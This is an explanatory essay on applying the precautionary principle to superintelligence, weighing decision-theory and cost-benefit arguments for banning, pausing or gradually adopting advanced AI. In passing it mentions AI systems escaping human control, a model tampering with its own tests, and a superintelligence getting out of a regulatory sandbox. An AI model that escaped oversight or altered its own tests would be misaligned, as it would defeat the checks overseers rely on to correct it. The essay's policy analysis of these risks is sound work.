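A government that endorses "the precautionary principle" without choosing a type has said very little, but it can easily fix that by choosing one. Vagueness is harder to fix because it remains after everyone has agreed on the wording.

Suppose a government tells two officials to apply the Wingspread Statement to a model that can carry out long tasks without supervision. The official at the interior ministry has read researchers' accounts of how such systems might escape human control. He takes these accounts as sufficient grounds to find a threat of harm, decides that only keeping the model off the market would avert it, and refuses to approve its release. The official at the health ministry wants signs of danger in this model itself before she calls it a threat.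 The company's tests show few, so she approves the release and orders monitoring. She adds that delay would also threaten human health, because the model could speed up drug research.

Neither official has misread the text, which doesn't define a threat, a sufficient proof or a precautionary measure.

Turner and Hartzell tried to repair the Wingspread wording and found that each repair caused a new difficulty. If the slightest sign of danger counts as a threat, then every risky activity poses one, perhaps even using a little weed killer in a kitchen garden. If a threat requires some preliminary evidence, someone has to say how much, and a demanding standard would make the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

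They also considered requiring whoever carries out the activity to take the most effective precautions. But people who don't understand how a harm would happen can hardly know which precautions would prevent it. A low standard of evidence therefore makes the principle easier to invoke but harder to follow. This is a particular difficulty for AI, because if nobody knows how a model might escape control, nobody knows whether monitoring it or limiting its computing power would be enough.

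The Wingspread text also sets no upper limit on precautions, and there is nearly always one more that would reduce the risk a little further. Adding the word "cost-effective" supplies a limit, but officials then have to compare costs with benefits, a method that many supporters of the principle distrust when the science is uncertain. Turner and Hartzell suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague, though they accept that a vague principle can still serve as a rallying point for people who share a commitment to the environment and to future generations.

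Lawyers can answer that many useful rules are vague. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, and no statute lists what this means for every driver, surgeon and builder. Sunstein cites the US Clean Air Act, which is closer to precaution. It tells regulators to set air-quality standards with an "adequate margin of safety", without saying how large the margin should be. In a 1980 case about lead, a federal appeals court applied this wording and did not require the regulator to show a medical consensus that the effects in question were clearly harmful.

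Officials and judges can apply a vague rule if they have past cases to guide them. "Reasonable care" means something fairly definite today because courts have applied it to so many accidents. Nobody can build up a similar body of cases about human extinction. Regulators could learn from smaller failures, such as a model that tampers with its own tests, but these may reveal little about what a much more capable system would do.

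The charge of vagueness therefore succeeds against anyone who quotes the Wingspread text as if it settled what to do about AI. It is weaker against Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which only rules out one excuse for inaction. A legislature can also reduce the vagueness by writing its own standards of harm, evidence and remedy. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, thinks critics may overstate the charge because several writers have already made the principle more precise for catastrophic harms. However, contradictions are also easier to find in a more precise principle.

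### Forbidding every option

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that the precautionary principle is paralysing because there are risks on every side. He writes that it "forbids the very steps that it requires" (reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Freeman Essay #141*, 2018). He is criticising the strong version, which he took in his 2003 article to cover any risk with a little scientific plausibility, however expensive the regulation.

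One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost more than $200 million a year and save between five and just over a hundred lives. Precaution would seem to require the lower limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water. If that could happen again, the strong version forbids the stricter limit as well as the existing one. A ban on nuclear power creates the same problem if it leads a country to burn more coal.

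Superintelligence might kill people, but going without it might also cost lives, if Nick Bostrom is right about the diseases it could cure. A regulator who must avoid every plausible risk of death can therefore neither allow it nor ban it. Allowing it after ten years of safety research would also break this rule, both because people would die during the wait and because the launch might still go wrong.

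Sunstein argues that so many people think the principle gives clear advice because they see only some of the risks. Because of loss aversion, they give more weight to a death that a new technology causes than to one it would have prevented. Many also believe that nature is benign, so they look for danger in what humans change and overlook natural dangers. They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic) and focus on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is (probability neglect). They also tend to look at one problem at a time and miss the side effects of solving it, which Sunstein calls system neglect.

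Some of this fits the debate about AI. Almost everyone has seen films in which machines turn on their makers, but nobody can picture the particular patient whom an unbuilt machine would have cured. But the availability heuristic should also lead people to worry too little about human extinction, because nobody remembers one. Farber reports that some supporters defend the precautionary principle as a corrective to how poorly people handle probabilities. And a bias can explain why someone fears AI without showing that the fear is mistaken.

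Sunstein calls the weak version unobjectionable and important, which his critics sometimes miss. America's *Laws of Fear*, a hostile review of his book, accuses him of siding with industry. Yet the reviewer argues that regulators should protect people from pollutants before the mechanism of harm is completely clear, which is very close to what Sunstein had already accepted.

A narrower form of the strong version, which counts only existential catastrophe, also avoids paralysis. The usual form contradicts itself because it counts every kind of harm, so a death from an untested drug and a death for lack of the drug both trigger the rule. Under the narrower form, deaths from diseases that AI could have cured don't trigger the rule, however many there are, so it can forbid building superintelligence without also forbidding refusal. Many people would find it heartless to ignore those deaths, but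 that doesn't make the rule contradictory. The contradiction returns only if going without AI could also end in existential catastrophe.

### Pascal's wager

Turner and Hartzell report that in 2002 Neil Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the bare possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require precautions. He compared it to the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. A well-known reply is that there might be a different God, who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. If nobody can rule out either God, the bare possibility of punishment gives no reason to believe. Manson objected to the catastrophe principle in the same way, because it is always possible that a precaution will itself lead to catastrophe.

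Refusing superintelligence could also lead to catastrophe, such as an engineered plague that only AI could have stopped. The same possibility weakened the case for maximin earlier. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an action, the precautionary principle forbids both building superintelligence and refusing it. The Salon essay treats even a low probability of existential catastrophe as unacceptable. A similar objection applies to it, because the probability of humanity dying out for lack of AI may be low but not zero.

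Pascal's reasoning can also support precaution. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller uses it to argue that people have prudential reasons to guard against catastrophes predicted by uncertain models of global systems, even if the models don't convince them. But these models connect particular human activities to disaster, so Haller's argument starts from more than a bare possibility.

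A defender of precaution can require that a threat have a plausible mechanism, as Stephen Gardiner and David Resnik do. This rules out the vengeful god, but perhaps not the plague, because biologists can describe how someone might engineer one.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a more general solution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportionate, which for him includes consistency. A version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Officials should choose the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Anyone who invokes the principle against AI must therefore apply the same standards of harm and evidence to the ban they propose.

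A ban on superintelligence passes Steel's test if no plausible mechanism leads from the ban to a catastrophe. Supporters of AI would point to the plague, or to a secret project in a country that ignored the ban and cared less about safety. If these dangers are as plausible as loss of control, the defender of precaution can't use Steel's test to recommend the ban. She could raise the standard of evidence until only one danger met it, or choose a milder precaution. A temporary pause, combined with more work on vaccines, might pass the test even if a permanent ban didn't.

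Steel's requirement answers the charge of self-contradiction by ruling out any recommendation that the principle would also forbid. The drawback is that the principle sometimes recommends nothing. Manson's objection still succeeds against versions that call for precaution against a merely possible harm. It fails against versions that require more evidence, but their defenders have to compare the danger of AI with the danger of going without it. An obvious way is to ask which is more likely to end in catastrophe.

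### Peterson's proof

Martin Peterson built his formal criticism on rules of this comparative kind. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that nobody can reasonably apply any version of the principle to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Despite the title, he didn't show that the principle contradicts itself. As Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains, he showed that it conflicts with other rules that he expected rational people to follow. The more powerful of his two theorems uses four assumptions:

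- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, people should not prefer the other.
- Total order: people can rank all the acts, and the ranking contains no circles.
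- The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble adapted from Steel:

| | Gain 10 | Gain 5 | Lose 5 | Lose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Changed gamble | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

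The change makes both the best and the worst results less likely. Suppose these effects cancel out, so that the two gambles are equally attractive. Suppose also that losing 10 is fatal. The precautionary rule then requires people to prefer the changed gamble, because the original is ten percentage points more likely to be fatal. But nobody can prefer one of two gambles while finding them equally attractive. Peterson's proof is more general, because it uses rough comparisons of likelihood instead of percentages, but the central conflict is the same.

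Dominance and total order are standard in decision theory, but Peterson introduced the Archimedean condition for this proof. Boyer-Kassem rejects it because people in this debate call an outcome fatal when they think no ordinary benefit could make up for it, and the condition assumes that some benefit could. He also objects that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while people want precaution against surprises too. The precautionary rule in the proof compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so it would rank a project with five different fatal outcomes, each 5% likely, as safer than a project with a single one at 10%.

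The philosopher Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, showed that the conflict survives much of this criticism. He allows for cases in which people can't say which of two events is more likely, or which of two outcomes is better. He drops dominance and total order, and replaces the Archimedean condition with the much weaker assumption that, in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still an acceptable choice. The precautionary rule never accepts such an act, so the rule and this assumption can't both hold.

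To keep the rule, a defender must therefore say that no benefit could justify a sufficient increase in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that a treatment for every known disease raised the chance of extinction this century from 10% to 11%. She could refuse it, as Hans Jonas probably would have. Or she could say that one percentage point isn't a "sufficient" increase, but then she has to say how large an increase would be, or the rule is again open to the objection that it is vague.

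Stewart also generalises Peterson's other theorem, which does not depend on trading good outcomes against bad ones. It concerns a cruder rule, under which two acts are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in some catastrophe. For example, one plan for AI might have a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a war that kills a hundred million people, while another has a 10% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of the war. Both have a 30% chance of catastrophe, so they are equally acceptable under the crude rule, but almost everyone would accept only the plan with the lower chance of extinction. To avoid this mistake, anyone who applies precaution to "decline" in general needs to rank the kinds of decline by how bad they are.

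The formal argument thus refutes the crude rule, as well as anyone who claims that precaution overrides all benefits but still accepts trade-offs in hard cases. It doesn't refute someone who consistently refuses to accept a higher risk of extinction for any benefit, though it shows how much she must give up. It also doesn't affect the weak version, which doesn't rank acts. Peterson himself thought the principle still had some role, for example as a guide to what people should believe about a risk.

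Stewart suggests weighing benefits first and applying caution afterwards. People who can't agree on one probability work with every probability they consider permissible. They keep only the options that have the highest expected value (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability) under at least one of these probabilities. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected value across all of the probabilities is highest.

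Here is an example with invented numbers. Success with superintelligence is worth 100 points if people build it now and 80 if they build it slowly. A catastrophe costs 1,000 points, and a ban is worth 0. Building slowly cuts the chance of catastrophe to a quarter. The options then have these expected values:

| Chance of catastrophe if people build now | Build now | Build slowly | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
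| 1% | 89 | 77 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | 26 | 0 |
| 40% | −340 | −28 | 0 |

If the permissible figures run from 1% to 20%, the ban is eliminated because building slowly is better at every figure in that range. Building now is best at 1%, but its lowest value is −120, so people should build slowly. If the range extends to 40%, the ban remains an option because it is best at 40%. Its lowest value is 0, compared with −28 for building slowly, so people should choose it. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse Stewart's order and put avoiding catastrophe first, which would favour the ban in both cases.

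Stewart's rule combines caution with trade-offs and gives a definite answer. But somebody still has to decide whether 40% belongs in the range.

### Guessing the probabilities

If officials need probabilities anyway, they could abandon the precautionary principle and calculate costs and benefits instead. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposes new federal guidance that would have American government agencies do this, applying quantified benefit-cost analysis even to existential risks. Officials would estimate the probability and monetary value of each effect of a policy, and would normally approve the policy only if its benefits exceeded its costs.

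Like Milton Friedman, he denies that Knightian uncertainty is a coherent idea for policymakers, and he adds a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back one dollar either way. To avoid sure losses like this, people must keep their probabilities consistent. An official can't avoid choosing a policy the way a person can refuse a bet with a stranger, because doing nothing is also a choice.

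The argument shows that probabilities should be consistent, but not that anyone knows them. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both avoid the sure loss. Phillips-Robins replies that people should improve poor estimates. This is good advice where evidence accumulates, as it does for car accidents, but it will take longer to help with a technology that nobody has built.

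He also argues that a precautionary principle with a plausibility threshold needs probabilities to set it, so officials might as well use them for the whole analysis. This seems too quick, since estimates as rough as Tokson's can show that a threat is credible without being precise enough for the whole analysis. His practical objection to maximin is stronger. An official looking for a policy that rules out the worst case will find none, because no policy can remove every possibility of a deadly pandemic.

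Phillips-Robins acknowledges weaknesses in his method. Some catastrophic risks have "fat tails", meaning extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, fat tails make the expected loss from climate change infinite, which would imply that a society should spend almost everything it produces to prevent that loss. An analyst can avoid this result by putting a finite value on human survival, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

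Tiny probabilities also cause trouble. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of producing a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could collapse the planet into a very dense ball. If extinction is bad enough, multiplying the loss by even that chance might give a figure large enough to justify a ban on accelerators. This is close to Manson's problem with the catastrophe principle. Phillips-Robins therefore wants officials to support their figures with a plausible case in words, especially when the result depends on a very small chance of a very large loss. He doesn't say exactly how plausible the case must be, and it probably isn't possible to set a precise threshold.

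The two officials from the ministries could easily disagree under this method too. Suppose a safety rule for AI would cost $50 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at no less than $600 trillion, and many other estimates are far higher. Using Posner's figure, the rule is worth $60 billion and passes if the interior ministry's official guesses that the risk is 1%, but it is worth $6 billion and fails if his colleague at the health ministry guesses 0.1%. Both have followed the instructions correctly, as they did with the Wingspread text.

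Benefit-cost analysis is therefore still vague when officials have to guess the probabilities, but it does show them where they disagree. In this example, the rule passes if the risk is above about 0.8%, so they only need to argue about whether it is. They must also use the same estimate when they judge other policies, which makes it harder to raise a danger against one technology and ignore it for another. The drawback is that people can easily mistake a precise-looking guess for a measurement.

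Farber's proposal makes the judgment more explicit. Officials would name the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how much weight, α, to give the worst. An option's score is α times its worst outcome plus (1 − α) times its best. If α is 1, only the worst outcome matters, as under maximin. At lower values, losing a large benefit also counts as something to guard against.

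For example, suppose that building superintelligence would be worth 60 at best and −100 at worst, and that refusing it would be worth 10 at best and −10 at worst. Refusal then scores higher for anyone who gives each option's worst outcome more than about 36% of the weight. That weight measures how cautious people want to be, not how likely the outcome is. Voters can sensibly argue about how cautious to be, though they would still need experts to tell them which outcomes are plausible enough to include.

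## Precaution in proportion: weighing errors and the value of waiting

Once officials have decided how cautious to be, they still have to choose a precaution and decide when to end it. Supporters of a middle view accept that officials should sometimes act before anyone has proven a harm. But they want officials to match the measure to the size of the threat and lift it once they know enough.

### The European Commission's criteria

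The best-known official statement of this view is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Commission wrote it partly to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. Officials may invoke the principle only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists, having evaluated it as fully as they can, still cannot determine the risk. Any measure should then meet six criteria, which the last column of the table applies to a rule for AI models.

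| Criterion | Meaning | Possible application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Match the measure to the chosen level of protection, without aiming at zero risk | Limit what a model may do, if this protects people as well as a ban would |
| Non-discrimination | Treat comparable cases alike | Apply the same rule to domestic and foreign models of equal ability |
| Consistency | Follow measures in similar areas where the data are complete | Demand about as much as from other technologies that could do equal harm |
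| Benefits and costs | Compare action with inaction, in the short and the long term | Count lost medicines as well as prevented accidents |
| Review | Change the measure as the science develops | Reconsider a ban when researchers develop better tests |
| Responsibility for evidence | Where appropriate, make producers supply the evidence | Have developers pay for safety research |

These criteria don't rule out refusal. The European Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, and told officials to consider harm that would appear decades later or fall on future generations. It also wanted them to consider the views of a minority of scientists, if those scientists were credible and reputable. Someone who believes that nobody could control a superintelligence can therefore defend a ban as proportionate, because no milder measure would protect people equally well.

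Under the review criterion, a measure lasts as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. A pause with a fixed end date fits this criterion poorly because it could expire before anyone had learned anything. European law already places the burden of proof on companies that sell drugs, pesticides and food additives, which they must show are safe before selling them. The Commission wanted officials to decide case by case whether to extend this requirement to other products.

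The criteria, like Daniel Steel's requirement of proportionality, rule out some careless uses of precaution but do not determine how much risk is too much. The Commission called that judgment "eminently political".

### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can make two mistakes. It can restrict a harmless technology, which forfeits a benefit *B*, or permit a harmful one, which causes a loss *L*. If *p* is the probability that the technology is harmful, restriction has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B* and permission has an expected cost of *pL*. Restriction is therefore better when

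*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

| Loss compared with benefit | Restrict if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999,999 times | 0.0001% |

The threshold approaches zero as *L* grows, and if the loss is unlimited, any probability above zero justifies restriction, as in Taleb's argument about ruin. But an enthusiast can equally claim that the benefits of AI are unlimited, and if both *B* and *L* are infinite, the threshold is undefined.

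Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces this problem to "protected values", which people refuse to trade for anything else. For example, someone may believe that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. Kaivanto argues that regulators must treat the losses from both mistakes as finite to compare them. On his account, the mildest versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are then compatible, because both require regulators to count the losses from each mistake in full. The extreme versions conflict because each treats one of the mistakes as infinitely bad.

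The threshold also depends on which restriction the regulator is considering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system would bring a benefit of 100 if harmless and cause a loss of 900 if harmful. A permanent ban would avoid the loss but give up the whole benefit. A pause would give up only 5 of the benefit, and researchers could use the time to prevent a third of the loss. With these options, the regulator should do nothing if the probability of harm is below about 1.6%, pause if it is between 1.6% and 14%, and ban the system if it is higher.

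Restrictions can cause harm too. Kaivanto gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which companies replaced with gases that did less damage to the ozone layer or none. Some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. A regulator considering a ban on AI should likewise count any danger the ban would create, such as secret development.

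### Breakeven analysis

Officials rarely know either cost as a single figure, but Cass Sunstein shows that a range is sometimes enough. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they don't know where in that range the benefits lie, because the lowest figure exceeds the cost. Similarly, they shouldn't ban a technology that costs society $500 million if its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion.

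This method, called breakeven analysis, works only if the range falls entirely on one side of the breakeven point. It could settle many arguments about ordinary AI products, such as whether a hospital's scan-reading software prevents enough missed tumours to justify its errors. For superintelligence, the possible harms run from nothing to extinction and the possible benefits from nothing to enormous wealth, so the range includes some values that would justify building it and others that would justify refusing. Officials could narrow the range by gathering evidence, so it matters how much they can learn.

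### Stop, wait or go

Kaivanto includes the quality of the evidence by borrowing from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Imagine that tests give every AI system a danger score. Harmless systems score 0 on average and harmful ones score *d*′, but individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The larger *d*′ is, the better the tests separate the two kinds of system. The regulator stops every system that scores above a cutoff, and the cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

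*x** = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln[ (1 − *p*)*B* / (*pL*) ].

When wrongly permitting a system has a higher expected loss than wrongly restricting one, the regulator should lower the cutoff and accept stopping more harmless systems. The table gives the share of harmless systems the regulator would stop at three levels of test quality, calculated with this formula.

| Expected cost of permitting, compared with restricting | Poor tests (*d*′ = 0.2) | Moderate tests (*d*′ = 1) | Good tests (*d*′ = 2) |
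|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46% | 31% | 16% |
| Twice as high | over 99.9% | 58% | 26% |
| 100 times as high | 100% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Where the figure is practically 100%, the regulator should stop every system, whatever its test results, which Kaivanto calls a red light. At the other extreme, where restriction would be the far worse mistake, the regulator should approve every system without waiting for better science. Between these extremes is an amber zone he calls "wait-and-monitor", in which test results can still change the decision.

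When tests are poor, even a small difference in expected losses justifies prohibition or approval, because the regulator would learn almost nothing by waiting for a result. If the tests are useless, the rule reduces to the threshold *B* / (*B* + *L*). Kaivanto uses this to explain why people who distrust scientists become polarised. Those who mostly fear AI want to stop it, while those who mostly hope for its benefits want to remove every restriction, and neither group expects evidence to settle the matter.

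If the harm an AI system could cause would far outweigh its benefits, good safety tests may be the only way to show that this harm is unlikely enough to justify using the system. People who want powerful AI therefore have a strong interest in better tests.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulator can also limit the harm from a mistaken approval by approving a product only on a small scale. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under supervision, usually for about six months, and the regulator may relax some rules during the trial. Britain's financial regulator popularized the term when it opened a sandbox in 2016. By 2024, regulators around the world were running 142 of them, mostly for financial technology. In May 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox called AI Airlock for medical devices that use AI.

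In Kaivanto's terms, the limits on time and scale keep the product in the amber zone, because a failure can harm only a few people. Meanwhile, the company and the regulator learn what the product does and whether changing the product or the rules would make it safer. The EU AI Act also requires member states to set up sandboxes.

Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build chatbots and other AI products. Nobody can list everything people might do with a model that writes, programs and uses the internet, whereas a regulator can list the main ways a scan reader might fail. A model can also cross borders easily once people can run it on their own computers. Kaivanto concludes that a sandbox suits a particular use of such a model but not the model itself. A superintelligence would be even less suitable, since a sandbox limits damage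 only if the system can't get out.

### Option value

A regulator that expects to learn more has a further reason not to do anything irreversible yet. As Kaivanto explains, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out in 1974 for the development of wilderness. A government that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but one that builds can't get the wilderness back. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

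For example, suppose developing the valley is worth 60, while preserving it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 50 on average, so a government that must make a final decision now should develop. But if scientists will know the answer in a year, the government should wait. It then has a 50% chance of keeping a valley worth 100 and a 50% chance of developing it a year late, which is worth perhaps 57. Waiting is worth 78.5 on average, which is better than either immediate choice, even for a government that doesn't mind risk.

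In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich extended the argument to substances that accumulate and do harm later. They found that greater scientific uncertainty can be a reason for stricter limits now, because those limits leave more room to act when the science improves. In part of their analysis, this holds only if people's wish to save for an uncertain future is, roughly, strong compared with their dislike of risk. Otherwise the prospect of better knowledge could make them less careful now, since they would expect to correct their mistakes later.

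The argument supports delaying superintelligence if launching it is irreversible and waiting leaves the choice open, but only if people learn something during the delay. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, since people who die in the meantime can't benefit from a later launch. This is why Bostrom's optimal delays are often short.

### How fast to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly AI should spread through an economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

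People in the model become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, its danger becomes apparent at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after twenty years to about 3%.

The best policy is usually to adopt the technology first in sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, extend it slowly to others, and speed up only when a disaster has become very unlikely. Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. This is because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because society loses relatively little by waiting a few more years when more of the benefits lie in the future.

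Companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it can't set separate taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the riskiest sectors until a disaster is unlikely enough.

The paper advises caution in interpreting these results because they depend on the model's assumptions. The model also measures damage in lost output, so it is more informative about unemployment or cyberattacks than about extinction. Its main lesson for the debate about refusal is that a government can forbid AI in some parts of the economy while allowing it in others.

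### A timing example

For extinction, a simpler calculation in the style of Binder's model shows how long waiting helps. Suppose that launching a superintelligent system today carries a 10% risk of destroying humanity, and that safety research reduces this risk *r* at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Meanwhile, other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a risk *h* of 1% a year, which a successful launch would remove. Waiting increases humanity's chance of survival as long as

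0.2 × *r* / (1 − *r*) > *h*.

The left side is the yearly gain from safety research, and the right side is the yearly loss to other dangers. The two are equal when *r* has fallen to about 4.8%, which takes about 3.7 years. Humanity's chance of survival is 90% if people launch immediately, 91.8% if they wait 3.7 years, and 89.3% if they wait ten years, so waiting ten years is slightly worse than not waiting at all.

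| Yearly reduction in the AI risk | Other dangers 1% a year | Other dangers 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | 33 years |
| 20% | 3.7 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 7.8 years |

A background risk of 1% a year is pessimistic because it implies about a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. At 0.1%, the best delays are much longer. The calculation also assumes that safety research keeps succeeding and that the system doesn't become more dangerous during the wait. If developers spend the time making it more capable, *r* may rise, and the delay would do harm.

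### Learning by using

The case for waiting is weaker if people can discover the dangers of AI only by using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, criticises Acemoglu and Lensman for assuming "lab learning", in which time alone reveals the harms. Researchers cannot easily find out in a laboratory whether AI will disrupt education or replace workers. In Gans's own model, the more widely people use AI in an initial period, the more likely they are to detect harm before deciding what to do in a later period.

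Here is an example with invented numbers. Each period of full use brings a benefit of 1, or causes damage of 4 as well if the technology is harmful, and the later period counts for 90% as much as the initial one. The best level of initial use is then:

| Probability that AI is harmful | If people can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full use | Full use |
| 20% | Full use | About 69% |
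| 35% | Full use | None |
| 45% | None | None |

At 35%, the regulator expects to lose 0.4 in the initial period. It should still accept that loss if people can stop, because it will know afterwards whether to continue, and the expected gain from continuing outweighs the loss. If they can't, it will learn about the harm too late to act on it.

Defenders of delay can therefore accept Gans's point for many ordinary uses of AI. He discusses harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people can observe and may be able to correct, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. For technologies whose effects may be hard to reverse, Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments, which would reveal some harms while people could still limit the damage.

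Small experiments will miss harms, such as gradual disempowerment, that appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. Regulators would have to watch for those harms as adoption spread.

### Safer until it falls

A stranger objection is that partial safety measures could make the final disaster worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

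They argue that AI safety may work like the chalk. Suppose that a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. Suppose also that failures are worse when systems are more powerful, and that safety measures delay failure until systems are more powerful. Safety measures would then increase the expected harm. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept, and consider several replies.

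An optimist may say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, which needs no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief lapse would be enough for disaster. Others hope to limit the damage when safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this helps with ordinary accidents but argue that it can't undo a catastrophe and may encourage people to build more powerful systems.

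Another reply is that the argument considers only the first failure. If developers would start again after a small disaster, preventing it saves lives and may not make a later one worse. *AI Safety* answers that the final catastrophe isn't certain, and that apparent safety might attract investment and bring that catastrophe closer.

Much depends on whether a small disaster would make people stop. Suppose that an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end the project for good, while a later one would kill all eight billion. Safety measures that prevent the early failure and let the project continue would reduce expected deaths only if they cut the chance of the later failure below 1 in 800,000. But if people would carry on after the early failure, those 10,000 deaths might not prevent the later one.

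The assumption that failure is certain is also very strong. *AI Survival Stories*, which shares two authors with the paper, takes seriously several ways humanity might survive. If failure is only possible, safety work can be worthwhile because it may prevent failure altogether.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't apply to every precaution. A limit on AI capability is like telling the climber to stay at four feet, and a ban is like keeping her on the ground. The danger comes from measures that make people confident enough to build more powerful systems. A sandbox could have this effect if every product that passed attracted money for a more powerful successor. A regulator could reduce the danger by setting a capability limit before a sandbox trial and raising it only when its tests could reliably tell a safe system at the next level from a dangerous one.

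## How strong is the evidence that AI could bring about human decline?

A limit on AI capability has drawbacks from the day it takes effect, so anyone who proposes one needs evidence that the danger is real. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence they need. Gardiner asked only that a threat be realistic, while benefit-cost analysis requires a probability that officials can defend. The available evidence also differs by the kind of decline. Most of the evidence about a sudden loss of control consists of expert opinion, theoretical argument and the behaviour of AI agents in tests. For gradual decline, researchers have studied people who use AI, but what they measured is only distantly related to the fate of humanity.

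### What AI researchers expect

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned published AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely they think future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was much lower, because a minority gave very high figures.

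AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%.

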